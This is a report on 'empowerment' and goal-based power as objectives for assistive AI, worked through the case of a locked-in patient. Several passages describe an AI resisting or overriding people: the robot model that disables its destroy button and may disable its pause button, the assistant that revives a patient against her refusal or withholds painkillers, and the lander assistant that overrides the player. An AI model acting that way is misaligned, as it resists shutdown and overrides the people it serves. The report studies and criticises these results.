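The EQ-5D starts from people's opinions of how bad it is to be unable to walk or wash. Some AI researchers instead propose counting the outcomes a person can bring about and giving each the same weight, whether or not the person cares about it. They weight outcomes equally because they expect an AI system that tries to work out what people want to get it wrong too often.

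### Why not work out what the person wants?

A helpful AI system is usually meant to learn a person's goals by watching them, then help. In an assistance game, a framework that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a robot and a human work towards a goal that only the human knows, and the robot has to infer it from what the human does. The robot can infer the wrong goal. For example, if a man walks to the fridge at seven every morning to get his insulin, a robot might conclude that he wants breakfast and start bringing him toast in bed.

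*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to expect a robot to mistake people's goals. People act in ways that don't serve their goals, may not know what those goals are, and change their minds. Even a slight error about the goal can lead the robot to do real harm. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) adds that the same behaviour can fit different goals, so a robot may still be unsure of a person's goals after long observation.

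The alternative is to make the person better able to pursue whatever goal they have. Myers and colleagues compare this to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions instead of choosing the best outcome for the child. The robot in the kitchen could clear the hallway and leave a light on, which helps the man whether he wants insulin or breakfast. To choose between such actions, the robot needs a number that goes up when the man can do more.

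### Empowerment

The best-known measure of this kind is empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced it, complained in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) that designers had to invent and adjust a new utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, for every case. They wanted a single function that would suit any animal or machine that can sense and act, and they took it from information theory.

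In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such questions can distinguish four possibilities and three can distinguish eight, so picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. An ACSA rating has eleven possible values, so it carries at most about 3.5 bits.

Empowerment is the most that an observer could learn about a person's actions by looking only at a later state of the world. If A is the action, or a series of actions, and S is the later state, the formula is:

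Empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, before anyone knows what the person did. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference, called the mutual information, is how much knowing the action reduces the uncertainty. It depends on how often the person chooses each action, so "max" means the largest value that any mix of actions can give. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity and calculate it the same way for a telephone line.

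The formula simplifies when each action has only one possible outcome. Knowing the action then removes all uncertainty about the resulting state, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) remains. H(S) is largest when all N reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ N.

For example, a woman in a hospital bed has a panel of six buttons and can press one. Two of them call the nurse, and the others turn on a lamp, a radio, a fan and a television. She can reach five states, so her empowerment is log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits. The second nurse button adds nothing because it leads to the same state as the first. If faulty wiring made every button turn on a random appliance, her empowerment would be zero, because the result would no longer depend on which button she pressed.

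The formula does not include what she wants. If the hospital replaced both nurse buttons with one for a heater and one for an air conditioner, her empowerment would rise to 2.6 bits, even though she would probably rather be able to call the nurse.

The score also depends on choices made by whoever calculates it. Looking two presses ahead instead of one would raise it, because two presses would let her combine the lamp with the radio. Counting each radio station as a separate state would also raise it, if she could choose between them.

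### Raising someone else's empowerment

Researchers first used empowerment to give machines a goal when they had no assigned task. Yuqing Du and colleagues applied it to helping people in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). Exact empowerment is hard to compute, so they ran many simulations of a person acting at random and measured how much the final states varied. An assistant that increased this variation could help a simulated person trapped among blocks on a grid by moving the blocks away.

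They also tried it in a game where the player lands a spacecraft. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, because a craft on the ground can reach fewer places than one in the air.

Myers and colleagues made the method work in more complicated settings. They replaced the maximum in the formula with effective empowerment, which is the information that a person's actions carry given how they actually behave. This is easier to estimate because the assistant can learn it by watching the person. But someone who always does the same thing scores zero, however many other things they could have done.

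Two trained neural networks are used to estimate effective empowerment. One predicts later states from the current situation and the person's action, and the other predicts them from the situation alone. The more the two predictions differ, the more the action mattered. The assistant's reward is the size of that difference, added up over time, with later moments counting for less.

They tested the assistant in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together. Its partner was a program that imitated human players. The table gives average scores in three kitchens, including those of an assistant that tried to infer the partner's goal and one that acted at random.

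| Kitchen | Raises effective empowerment | Infers the goal | Du's method | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new assistant did best in all three. In one kitchen it learned to wait for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. These results show that an assistant can be useful without a model of anyone's goals. But no real people took part, and players in Overcooked all want the same thing, so the game can't show what happens to someone with unusual wishes.

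### What the theorem guarantees

Myers and colleagues also proved a theorem that links empowerment to how well people achieve their goals:

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

E is the person's effective empowerment, and J is the reward the person gets, averaged over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better of two actions. Rearranging the formula shows that J is at least (e / β) × √E, so raising empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for the average reward. The theorem holds when the calculation extends far enough into the future.

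The theorem gives a lower bound on a person's average reward, which may be much higher. If their empowerment is zero, the theorem guarantees only that their average reward is at least zero, which is true of everyone by definition. So it supports expecting good results for people with high scores, but not bad results for people with low ones. This matters for locked-in people, who have low scores but mostly don't rate their own lives poorly.

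The proof also assumes two things about the world and the person. The first is that the person could reach any state, given unlimited time. This is false for anyone whose injury permanently prevents walking if the states include walking, and for everyone if they include a dead person being alive again.

The second assumption is that all goals are equally likely, where a goal is a way of spreading value across the possible states. This means the assistant has no reason to expect a person to want one state more than another. Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work without this assumption, but only with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. The assistant would then need to know what people tend to want, and this approach is meant to work without that knowledge.

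Suppose an assistant can clear a resident's way to some of the ten rooms in her care home. It can open up either nine rooms, all except the one where her grandson visits, or four rooms including that one. If she is equally likely to want any of the ten, the first plan succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. The first also gives her more empowerment, 3.2 bits against 2. But if all she wants is to see her grandson, only the second plan succeeds.

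The theorem's average includes this woman as one of ten imaginary residents, and the nine who want other rooms outweigh her. Averaging makes sense if the assistant knows nothing about her or is planning for a whole population, but it is a poor guide to what someone wants when she has wanted the same thing for years. Some severely disabled people may have unusually narrow wishes, like the Dutch ALS patients who lost interest in what they could no longer do.

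Myers and colleagues accept that empowerment can conflict with what people want. They point out that a couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children.

### Is empowerment nearly all an AI needs?

Jacob Cannell answered these objections in his 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He suspects that almost everyone, whatever their values, would like more wealth, health, power and future options, which are useful for nearly any long-term goal. An AI system that maximized a person's options would therefore take much the same steps as one that knew the person's goals. Its help would also remain useful if those goals changed, since the same resources would serve the new ones.

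If Cannell is right, the theorem's assumption that all goals are equally likely matters less, because a better wheelchair would help the resident who wants to see her grandson as well as the nine who want other rooms.

The argument is weaker when it is time to use the resources. In a reply to readers of *Empowerment is (almost) all we need*, Cannell accepts that someone who spends $100 on a nice meal gives up some future options for pleasure now, and that an AI system that maximized only empowerment would always keep the money. He therefore claims only that empowerment can stand in for people's long-term wishes, which is why the title says "almost". The system would have to learn their short-term wishes in some other way, which he thinks is easier.

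How much "almost" leaves out depends on the person. For a healthy 25-year-old who hasn't decided on a career, the long-term part may be most of what they want. The man with ALS who spelled out messages through a brain implant wanted a new bed and a place at the next day's barbecue. Wishes like his are almost entirely short-term, so an objective based on empowerment would have to learn them from him.

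### An assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied empowerment to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They worked on assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then doesn't match what the programmer wants, and a programmer who accepts it has to fix the mistake. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious parts and stops when the programmer has a decision to make.

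Their method, Empower, makes training examples from existing programs. It cuts a program at a random point, and a language model reads the part before the cut and estimates how likely the actual next words were. Empower keeps the longest stretch of those words whose probability stays above a threshold. The assistant then learns to write that stretch and stop.

Completing predictable text for a programmer raises the programmer's empowerment, because typing that text would give the programmer little influence over how the program turns out. The information that an action carries about the future can't be greater than the uncertainty about the action, so predictable text must have low empowerment. Unpredictable text can also have low empowerment. For example, the name a programmer gives a variable is hard to predict, but it usually makes no difference to what the program does.

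In simulations, the language model Gemma played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Its success rate was on average 192 per cent higher with assistants trained using Empower than with assistants that had learned from ordinary stretches of code. However, Gemma had also written the programs in the training data, so the assistants had learned to predict the same model they were helping.

Eighteen people then worked on a programming problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One used Empower and the other was an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit.

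| Result | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference for Empower was significant (p = 0.015), but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.240). The first p-value is one-sided, and a two-sided test would double it to about 0.03. Empower's acceptance rate was higher because it made fewer suggestions. By these figures, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant.

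The study is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts them less and makes fewer wrong guesses. It is weaker evidence that empowerment explains this preference, because Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, and people may prefer short ones. The researchers also didn't measure whether the programmers could bring about a wider range of results.

Ellis and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, in which the effective empowerment of AI agents correlated closely with their performance on web tasks. This result fits the theorem, since both concern averages over many tasks.

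### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham think channel capacity is the wrong formula, because it has no clear connection to whether people can get what they want. Their alternative, goal-based power, starts from a list of possible goals. A goal is a set of states that would count as success, such as all the states in which the resident is with her grandson. The robot needs a model of how she would act if she had each goal, but it doesn't need information about which goals she actually has.

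*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) first scores a person's capability, C, of attaining each goal. C is 1 if she has already attained the goal and 0 if the process has ended without her attaining it. Otherwise, C is the average capability in the states that might come next, multiplied by a number slightly below 1. C is therefore the probability that she attains the goal, reduced for delay. If the multiplier is 0.99, C is about 0.90 for a goal she is certain to attain in ten steps.

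The second step combines the capabilities into one score:

Power = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₖ^ζ)

Each of the k goals has one term, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, with Heitzig and Potham favouring 2. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of eight goals they choose, without delay, has a power of log₂ 8, or 3 bits, the same as the empowerment of someone who can reach eight states.

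Squaring the capabilities rewards reliability. Raising a capability from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19 to the sum, while raising one from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. Suppose the woman in the hospital bed has two buttons. If one turns on the lamp and the other turns on the radio, her empowerment and her goal-based power are both 1 bit. Now suppose the first button turns on either the lamp or the radio, with equal chance, and the second turns on either the fan or the television in the same way. Her empowerment is still 1 bit, because anyone who sees the result can tell which button she pressed. Her goal-based power falls to zero, because she has a capability of one half for each of four goals, so the squares add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Zero seems the better score, since she can no longer count on getting any of the four.

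Goal-based power also allows for human mistakes, whereas channel capacity assumes that people use their options perfectly. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person picks from a menu and is more likely to choose wrongly when it is longer. For someone who is moderately good at choosing (β = 3), a menu of about 19 items gives the most power, 2.4 bits. A menu of 100 items gives only 1.5 bits, though the person's empowerment would be 6.6 bits if they never made a mistake. Because people make mistakes, a robot that maximizes goal-based power would sometimes ask them to confirm an order, while one that maximizes empowerment would have no reason to.

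Unlike the EQ-5D, goal-based power takes help from other people into account, because it defines a capability as the chance that a goal comes about, given how everyone else is likely to behave. If a carer will wash the woman whenever she signals for it, being clean counts as a goal she can attain.

But the 2026 formula also counts things that would have happened anyway. A man on a coach tour of ten towns who has no say in the route is certain to reach every town. If being in each town is a possible goal and each leg is one step, his power is about 3.2 bits, although his empowerment is zero. The 2025 version could avoid this, because Heitzig and Potham suggested choosing the list of goals so that each possible course of events fulfils exactly one. The tour would then count as a single goal, and his power would be zero.

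The two measures do share a weakness. Heitzig and Potham derive their formula from axioms, or basic requirements. One of these is neutrality, which means that only the capabilities matter and not which goals they belong to. Being able to see a grandson counts the same as being able to see the laundry room. The score also depends on how the goals are listed. If "go to the barbecue" is split into "go and eat a burger" and "go and eat a sausage", someone who can do both gets credit for two goals instead of one. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for faults in the whole approach, including the choice of goals.

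So far, they have tested their approach only on a small scale. In their 2025 experiment, a robot shared a grid with one simulated person who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. In the 2026 paper, they add proofs but no experiments, and promise a companion paper on estimating the scores in larger worlds and testing the approach. They also combine the scores of many people into one total that gives the least powerful the most weight.

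Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise for people whose goals are partly known. The robot could weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and update the weights as it learns. Suppose the care-home assistant is 90 per cent sure that the resident wants to see her grandson, and spreads the other 10 per cent over the remaining nine rooms. Opening up those nine rooms has a 10 per cent chance of giving her what she wants, while opening up the four that include her grandson's has a 93 per cent chance. The assistant would correctly choose the four, but only because it had gone back to estimating what she wants.

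## What score does a person who can only blink get?

The same person, able only to blink, may score zero bits or score higher than someone who walks about freely, depending on who else is in the room, what equipment is available, how far ahead the score is calculated and which outcomes are counted as separate.

The brother and sister in the example below are invented for this report, and no published study reports their scores, but their setting is standard. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, review experiments in which an agent moves over a floor divided into squares. At each step it goes one square north, south, east or west, or stays where it is. Each move has only one possible result, so the agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of squares it could end up on.

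### Walking, blinking and asking a carer

Paul can walk. On a floor with no walls, he could be on any of 5 squares after one step, 13 after two and 481 after fifteen (2n² + 2n + 1 after n steps). His empowerment over fifteen steps is log₂ 481, or 8.9 bits.

His sister Claire has had a brainstem stroke, sits in a wheelchair and can only blink. If she is alone, the chair will be on the same square after fifteen steps, however often she blinks. She can reach only one square, so her score is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

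Then a carer comes in and offers to push the chair. To learn which of the five moves she wants, he has to ask three yes-no questions, because two answers can distinguish only four moves. Suppose each answer takes one step, and he moves the chair as soon as he has the third. Claire then gets five moves in fifteen steps, which puts 61 squares within reach and gives her a score of 5.9 bits, two-thirds of Paul's.

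The carer could raise Claire's score by asking where she wants to go instead of which way to go. Seven answers can pick out one of 128 squares, and the other eight steps are enough to push her to any of them. Her score is then 7 bits, with the same carer, chair and blink.

When the carer leaves, Claire's score returns to 0. Salge and colleagues also define an average over all the situations an agent may be in, weighted by how likely each one is. If the carer is with Claire for eight hours a day and asks about each move, Claire's average is about 2 bits. It would be lower if she couldn't tell whether anyone was watching when she blinked.

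Real patients depend on helpers in the same way. *Comparison of eye tracking, electrooculography and an auditory brain-computer interface* describes a 55-year-old Norwegian man, locked in for six years by ALS, who spelled with a letter board that he could use only when someone held it up in front of him. When his eyes were too tired to pick out a group of letters, the helper pointed to the groups one by one.

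Claire's 5.9 bits measure what she could do with the carer's help, whether or not she does it. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call this potential empowerment in *The Geometry of Empowerment* and compare it to the options of a hiker standing on a peak with many trails down. Her effective empowerment, which depends on what she chooses, would be zero if she asked for the window every time.

### How far ahead to look

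The table shows how the scores change with the number of steps, with the carer asking about each move.

| Steps | Paul, walking | Claire, with a carer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits | 0 bits |
| 3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| 60 | 12.8 | 9.7 |
| 600 | 19.5 | 16.3 |

Claire moves a third as far as Paul, so over a long time she can reach about a ninth as many squares. That puts her score about 3.2 bits below his, however large the totals become. Because the gap stays about the same while both scores grow, her score goes from zero over one step to 84 per cent of his over 600.

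Claire and Paul can get the same score if the floor has edges. Salge and colleagues point out that on a floor of 100 squares, an agent with 100 steps can reach any square from any other, so it scores log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, wherever it starts. Claire would get 33 moves in that time, and crossing a ten-by-ten floor from corner to corner takes 18, so she and Paul would both score 6.6 bits.

Salge and colleagues consider it a fault for a measure to give everyone the same score, because it then can't guide anyone's choices. Too short a horizon is also a problem, because over a single step, a prisoner whose cell walls are one step away scores the same as someone standing in an open field.

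The objective in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a randomly chosen later moment rather than a fixed horizon. A discount factor determines how far off that moment tends to be, about ten steps with a factor of 0.9 and about a hundred with 0.99. The objective also measures each action separately and then adds up the results. A single yes-no answer can carry at most 1 bit, while one of Paul's five moves can carry 2.3 bits.

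### What counts as a different outcome

So far the score has counted only the chair's position. But Claire could also use the same fifteen answers to tell the carer something. If he writes them all down, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible records, and Claire scores 15 bits, more than the 8.9 bits Paul gets for walking.

The comparison is unfair to Paul because it records everything Claire does but only where he finishes. Recording each of his moves too would give 5¹⁵ possible records, or 34.8 bits. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent that can sense every action it has ever taken scores the logarithm of the number of its possible action sequences, whatever its situation. The score then reflects how many different things someone can do, regardless of their effects.

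Counted this way, a conversation quickly adds up to many bits. *A dataset of EEG and EOG from an auditory EOG-based communication system* describes equipment that detects eye movements through electrodes and can ask a locked-in person a question every nine seconds. The reported rate of 6.7 bits a minute counts one full bit per question, which assumes that no answer is misread. At that rate, an hour of questions would come to about 400 bits.

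A speech implant would add even more to the score. The man in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* had ALS, weakness in all four limbs and badly slurred speech, though he was not locked in. Electrodes in his brain recorded his attempts to speak, and software turned them into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. More than eight months after the operation, its accuracy was 97.5 per cent. One word chosen from 125,000 carries up to 17 bits, so a single word could count for more than fifteen steps of walking if the assessor treats each word as a different state of the world.

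### When the carer misreads an answer

Suppose the carer asks Claire whether she wants the window open, and misreads her blink 10 per cent of the time. A perfectly read answer would carry 1 bit. The 10 per cent chance of error leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the answer carries 0.53 bits.

Goal-based power, the alternative from Heitzig and Potham, gives a different figure. Claire has two possible goals, an open window and a closed one, and a 0.9 chance of attaining whichever she has. With an exponent of 2 and no discount for delay, the squares add up to 1.62, and log₂ 1.62 is 0.70 bits. (This counts only the two outcomes as goals. Counting the present state as a goal already attained would raise every score but keep the order the same.)

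| How often the carer misreads her | Empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 |

The scores can be negative by design. Heitzig and Potham prefer an exponent of 2 partly because someone whose outcomes are entirely random then scores as far below zero as someone in full control scores above it. But this exponent gives a strange result when the carer misreads 30 per cent of Claire's answers. If the carer never asked her and always opened the window, she would be certain of one goal and have no chance of the other, and her goal-based power would be exactly 0. Asking her gives a slightly lower score, even though she would get the window the way she wants it 70 per cent of the time instead of about half. Her empowerment, by contrast, is higher when the carer asks.

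That matters for brain-computer interfaces, where Birbaumer's procedure moves on to personal questions once the software gets 65 to 70 per cent of answers right. A patient at that level might score no higher on goal-based power than a patient who is never asked anything.

Asking again is an effective remedy for mistakes. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot should have an order confirmed once if the person makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1 per cent. By their formula, one confirmation raises the score from 0.67 to 0.89 bits, and a second lowers it to 0.88 because of the delay. The same calculation applies when the carer makes the mistake. Silvoni and colleagues show that the man who spelled through a brain implant had a similar safeguard, since he had to confirm each selection by making it again.

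### Total paralysis and death

If Claire loses her blink as well, she can no longer answer the carer's questions. Nothing she tries to do changes what happens next, so her empowerment is 0 bits, the same as a dead person's, over any horizon and under any description of the state.

Salge and colleagues write that "vanishing empowerment is equivalent to the agent's death". They consider this a strength, because an agent that tries to keep its empowerment high will avoid dying. They had animals and robots in mind. Applied to a patient, this equivalence does not distinguish between a woman listening to her daughter read aloud, a woman in pain that nobody has noticed, and a woman who died last week. It also applies to Claire as she was before, whenever she was alone.

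Being able to perceive things doesn't raise the score if the person can't affect them. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as quantifying "the options available and visible to the organism", and an option has to be both. In one grid experiment, the floor had a box on it. When the agent could push the box, seeing it raised the scores of nearby squares. When the box was fixed, the scores were the same whether or not the agent could see it. Salge and colleagues comment that an agent that can no longer affect the box might as well stop sensing it. For a totally paralysed person, music, a view or a familiar voice could be like the fixed box, and these may be most of what they have left to enjoy.

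Equipment can raise the score above zero. Séguin and colleagues mention studies suggesting that a sound-based interface could restore a yes-no code. The man with the implant matched the target tone in 86.6 per cent of trials. If his errors were random, each answer carried about 0.43 bits, so fifteen answers would carry about 6.5 bits. Before the operation, he might have scored close to zero.

Goal-based power can give a totally paralyzed person a different score from a dead one, but only by counting things that happen to the person. The 2026 formula also credits people with what would have happened anyway, so Claire would get credit for her grandson's Sunday visits. By the same formula, a dead woman would get credit for anything on the list that doesn't require her presence, such as her grandson passing his exams. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that deciding who counts as a human will cause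 problems when their method covers very large groups.

### Setting the bits beside people's ratings

The table puts the fifteen-step scores next to the ACSA ratings that come closest to each case.

| Case | What counts as an outcome | Empowerment | ACSA ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks | Final square | 8.9 bits | No comparison group in the French surveys |
| Blinks, carer asks about each move | Final square | 5.9 | Median +2 among people relying on a yes-no code (Rousseau) |
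| Blinks, carer asks for a destination | Final square | 7.0 | The same people |
| Blinks, carer writes down the answers | All fifteen answers | 15 | The same people |
| Blinks, alone | Final square | 0 | The same people |
| Totally paralysed, with an implant | All fifteen answers | About 6.5 | No published scores |
| Totally paralysed, no equipment | Either | 0 | Nobody can answer |
| Dead | Either | 0 | None |

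Bits and ACSA points have no common unit, so an ACSA score of +2 can't be called more or less than 5.9 bits. One more bit means twice as many outcomes, while one more point means a tenth of the distance between the worst and best times of a person's life. The zeros don't match either, since 0 bits means no influence at all and 0 on the ACSA is halfway between those two times. The scales can be compared only by how they rank people, or periods of one person's life.

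Ranking people by their options partly matches ranking them by how they rate their own lives. Rousseau and colleagues found slightly lower ratings among people who relied on a yes-no code, who generally have fewer options than those who can speak or type. But Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues found that, if anything, the people with the least physical function rated their lives higher.

The option-based score gives the same number of bits to two people who have the same ability to blink and the same carer and equipment, even if one rates her life at +3 and the other at −4. Claire's score falls from 5.9 bits to 0 each time her carer goes to lunch, though she would be unlikely to say her life was worse than ten minutes earlier.

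The two orders can also differ for a mathematical reason. The guarantee that empowerment helps with unknown goals assumes that all goals are equally likely. Ji and colleagues show that when some goals are more likely than others, a state with high empowerment may not help at all. Five moves of a wheelchair give Claire 5.9 bits of empowerment, but they help her very little if she wants to tell her brother a joke.

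Empowerment can conflict with how a person ranks periods of her own life. Suppose Claire rates her present life at +3, and the −5 on her scale is the year of her divorce, when she was healthy and could walk and talk. She rates her life after the stroke above that year, even though she had far more options then and so a higher empowerment score. This conflict wouldn't arise if her worst time was the first few weeks after the stroke. The published ratings don't show which period each person chose as the worst.

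## What would an assistant that maximizes options do for that person?

Researchers have tested option-maximizing assistants on grids, in a cooking game and a spacecraft-landing game, and with programmers, but none of these tests included a locked-in person. Heitzig and Potham call tests with real people "crucially needed". For now, we can tell how such an assistant would treat Claire, the woman who can only blink, only by working through the formulas.

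By comparison, an assistant that follows Claire's self-assessment asks her how her life is going and what would make it better, and acts on her answers.

### A better communication device

Both assistants would get Claire an eye-tracker. A yes-no answer carries at most 1 bit, while choosing one of 26 letters carries up to 4.7, so fifteen steps could carry up to about 70 bits instead of 15. Claire would probably ask for the device too, since locked-in people who communicate more easily tend to rate their lives higher. The evidence that the devices themselves help is weak, though.

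Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant that maximizes goal-based power to improve communication partly because it needs to make commitments. A commitment is a binding promise about how the assistant will react, for example that two long blinks will always bring the nurse. If Claire knows this, she can plan around it and attain more of her goals. An assistant that maximized plain empowerment would have no reason to tell her. Six unlabelled buttons score as many bits as six labelled ones, because the score depends only on what each button does.

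The two assistants might put different buttons on the screen. Suppose Claire's eyes tire quickly and she can manage only four. Heitzig and Potham describe how their assistant could choose them. It picks four goals at random and works out the best plan for each. Then it assigns every other goal to the plan that serves it best, improves each plan for its group of goals, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each button ends up serving as many goals as possible. "Talk to my brother" gets a button only if talking to Paul would serve many goals on the list. An assistant that asked Claire would include it because she said she wanted it.

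Devices also break, and Claire would then have to go back to communicating by blinking to whoever is in the room. Heitzig and Potham suggest building a small chance of failure into the assistant's model of the world, so that it has a reason not to let people depend on it too much. In Claire's case, that could mean keeping a paper letter board by the bed and making sure a carer knows how to use it.

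### Pain and anxiety

Relieving Claire's pain might not change her score. She can blink just as well with a sore shoulder, and with the carer's help she can still reach 61 squares. Relieving anxiety, which was common in Bruno's survey, might not change her score either. An assistant that maximized empowerment would have no reason to treat the pain or the anxiety, while one that asked Claire how she was would soon learn about both.

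Goal-based power gives the assistant some reason to help. This measure depends on how reliably a person chooses the action that serves her goal, and Heitzig and Potham let that reliability vary with her condition. If pain makes it hard for Claire to concentrate on spelling, as Bonin and colleagues suspect it does for many patients, relieving the pain would raise her score.

The same reasoning counts against some treatments. Suppose pain makes Claire answer 10 per cent of yes-no questions wrongly, and a strong painkiller would end the pain but make her so drowsy that she got 20 per cent wrong. Her goal-based power over each question would fall from 0.70 to 0.36 bits, and her empowerment from 0.53 to 0.28. An assistant that maximized either score would therefore withhold the painkiller.

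The designers could add "being free of pain" to the list of possible goals, but the effect depends on how they write the list. If Claire can attain a hundred goals, adding freedom from pain as one more raises her power by only 0.014 bits, so a slight loss of alertness would outweigh it. If the list instead has two versions of each of the hundred goals, one with pain and one without, being able to choose relief doubles the number she can attain. That adds one bit to her power.

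Even then, the extra bit comes from her having the choice, not from her being comfortable. A permanent cure would leave her with a hundred pain-free goals, which score the same as a hundred painful ones, so the assistant would prefer a painkiller she could turn on and off to a cure.

Many patients would like to control their own pain relief, so the assistant might often do the right thing by giving them a way to ask for it. But about half of the people in pain in Bonin's survey had told nobody about it. Once Claire can ask, her score gives the assistant no reason to find out whether she is in pain and hasn't said so.

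### Refusing resuscitation

Suppose Claire has said that she doesn't want to be resuscitated, as 58 per cent of Bruno's respondents did, and then her heart stops. She will have no options if she dies, but if she lives she will have 5.9 bits of empowerment whenever her carer is with her. An assistant that maximized her empowerment would therefore have her revived whether or not she had refused.

Being able to refuse is itself an option, but the plain count gives an assistant that cares about options little reason to protect it. Adding death to the 61 squares Claire can reach makes 62 outcomes, which raises her score by 0.02 bits. If she uses the option, she loses all 5.9 bits.

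The option counts for more in Heitzig and Potham's long-term score, but still not enough. The simplest version of the score adds a penalty for each period of a person's life, and the assistant tries to keep the total low. The penalty is 1 for someone with no power, a half for someone with 1 bit of power and a quarter for someone with 2 bits.

Suppose Claire has 1 bit, and being able to refuse would give her 2 bits for the coming year. Her heart will stop at the end of that year, and if she is revived she will live another ten years with 1 bit. Counting one penalty a year and ignoring any discount for later years, the results are:

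| What the assistant does | Penalty over eleven years |
|---|---|
| Always revives her | 5.5 |
| Lets her decide, and she accepts resuscitation | 5.25 |
| Lets her decide, and she refuses | 10.25 |

Letting her decide scores higher only if the chance that she refuses is below 5 per cent. Heitzig and Potham reach a similar conclusion about self-harm in general, though without a formal analysis. They expect the assistant to give people the means to harm themselves only if it believes that they are thinking clearly and most probably won't use those means, so this right would be available mainly to people who don't want to exercise it.

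Their work on confirmation is more helpful here. A carer who misreads one blink in ten could easily record a refusal that Claire never made. If the assistant asks twice and starts again whenever the two answers differ, the chance of recording the wrong decision falls from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Requiring a third matching answer would cut it to 0.14 per cent. The assistant in their model eventually obeys, because if it never did, the person would not have had the choice.

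However, that model concerns a choice between two outcomes that count equally, and an assistant that doesn't look beyond the present moment. An assistant that cares about Claire's later power has a reason to keep asking, since each delay keeps her options open. It also can't ask during a cardiac arrest, when she is unconscious, so her confirmations would have to come beforehand and the assistant would have to treat them as settled.

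A reader of Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay on empowerment raised a harder case with him. She imagined living for 500 years, climbing mountains and proving theorems, and then deciding she had had enough. Cannell conceded that a system that maximized only her empowerment would never favor her giving up, though by then it might have made her powerful enough to do so anyway. She replied that if she had to overpower the system or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want, it had already failed.

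Cannell then argued that preventing suicide is the right result. He imagined Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray causes a tumour in his brain. Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and even afterwards he would probably accept a treatment to remove the effects. Cannell therefore thinks Bob's earlier wish to live should outweigh his later wish to die.

This is a good reason to treat depression before acting on someone's wish to die. But half of the happy people in Bruno's survey refused resuscitation, so refusing it is not the same as being suicidal. Letting the earlier self decide could also work against someone who wants to live after a stroke. Many healthy people, like most of the emergency staff asked about spinal injuries, don't think they would be glad to be alive if severely paralysed. If Claire had been one of them, Cannell's rule would let her old opinion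 outweigh her present wish to live.

Heitzig and Potham also examine whether a person could refuse the assistant itself. In their model, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either one. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because losing the robot would permanently reduce the person's power.

The pause button is less secure for someone who relies heavily on the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot running and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button on only if she has less than about a one-in-eleven chance of pressing it at any given step. The more power the person gets from the robot, the lower this limit is. Claire would get nearly all her power from an assistant that read her blinks, so she might be unable to switch it off for an afternoon.

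Following Claire's ratings would not necessarily protect her refusal either. An assistant that tried to maximize the total of her future ratings would also revive her if she usually rated her life at +3, because her death would end the ratings. An assistant would honour her refusal only if it treated her decision as binding, regardless of either predicted score.

### Dividing help between people

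An assistant that serves several people has to combine their scores. Simply adding the bits favours people who already have many options. Suppose an assistant has time either to give Claire a board of eight messages, which would take her from 1 bit to 3, or to help Paul get a car, which would take him from 9 bits to 12. The table compares the plain sum with Heitzig and Potham's total, which adds up the same penalties as before and converts the result back into bits.

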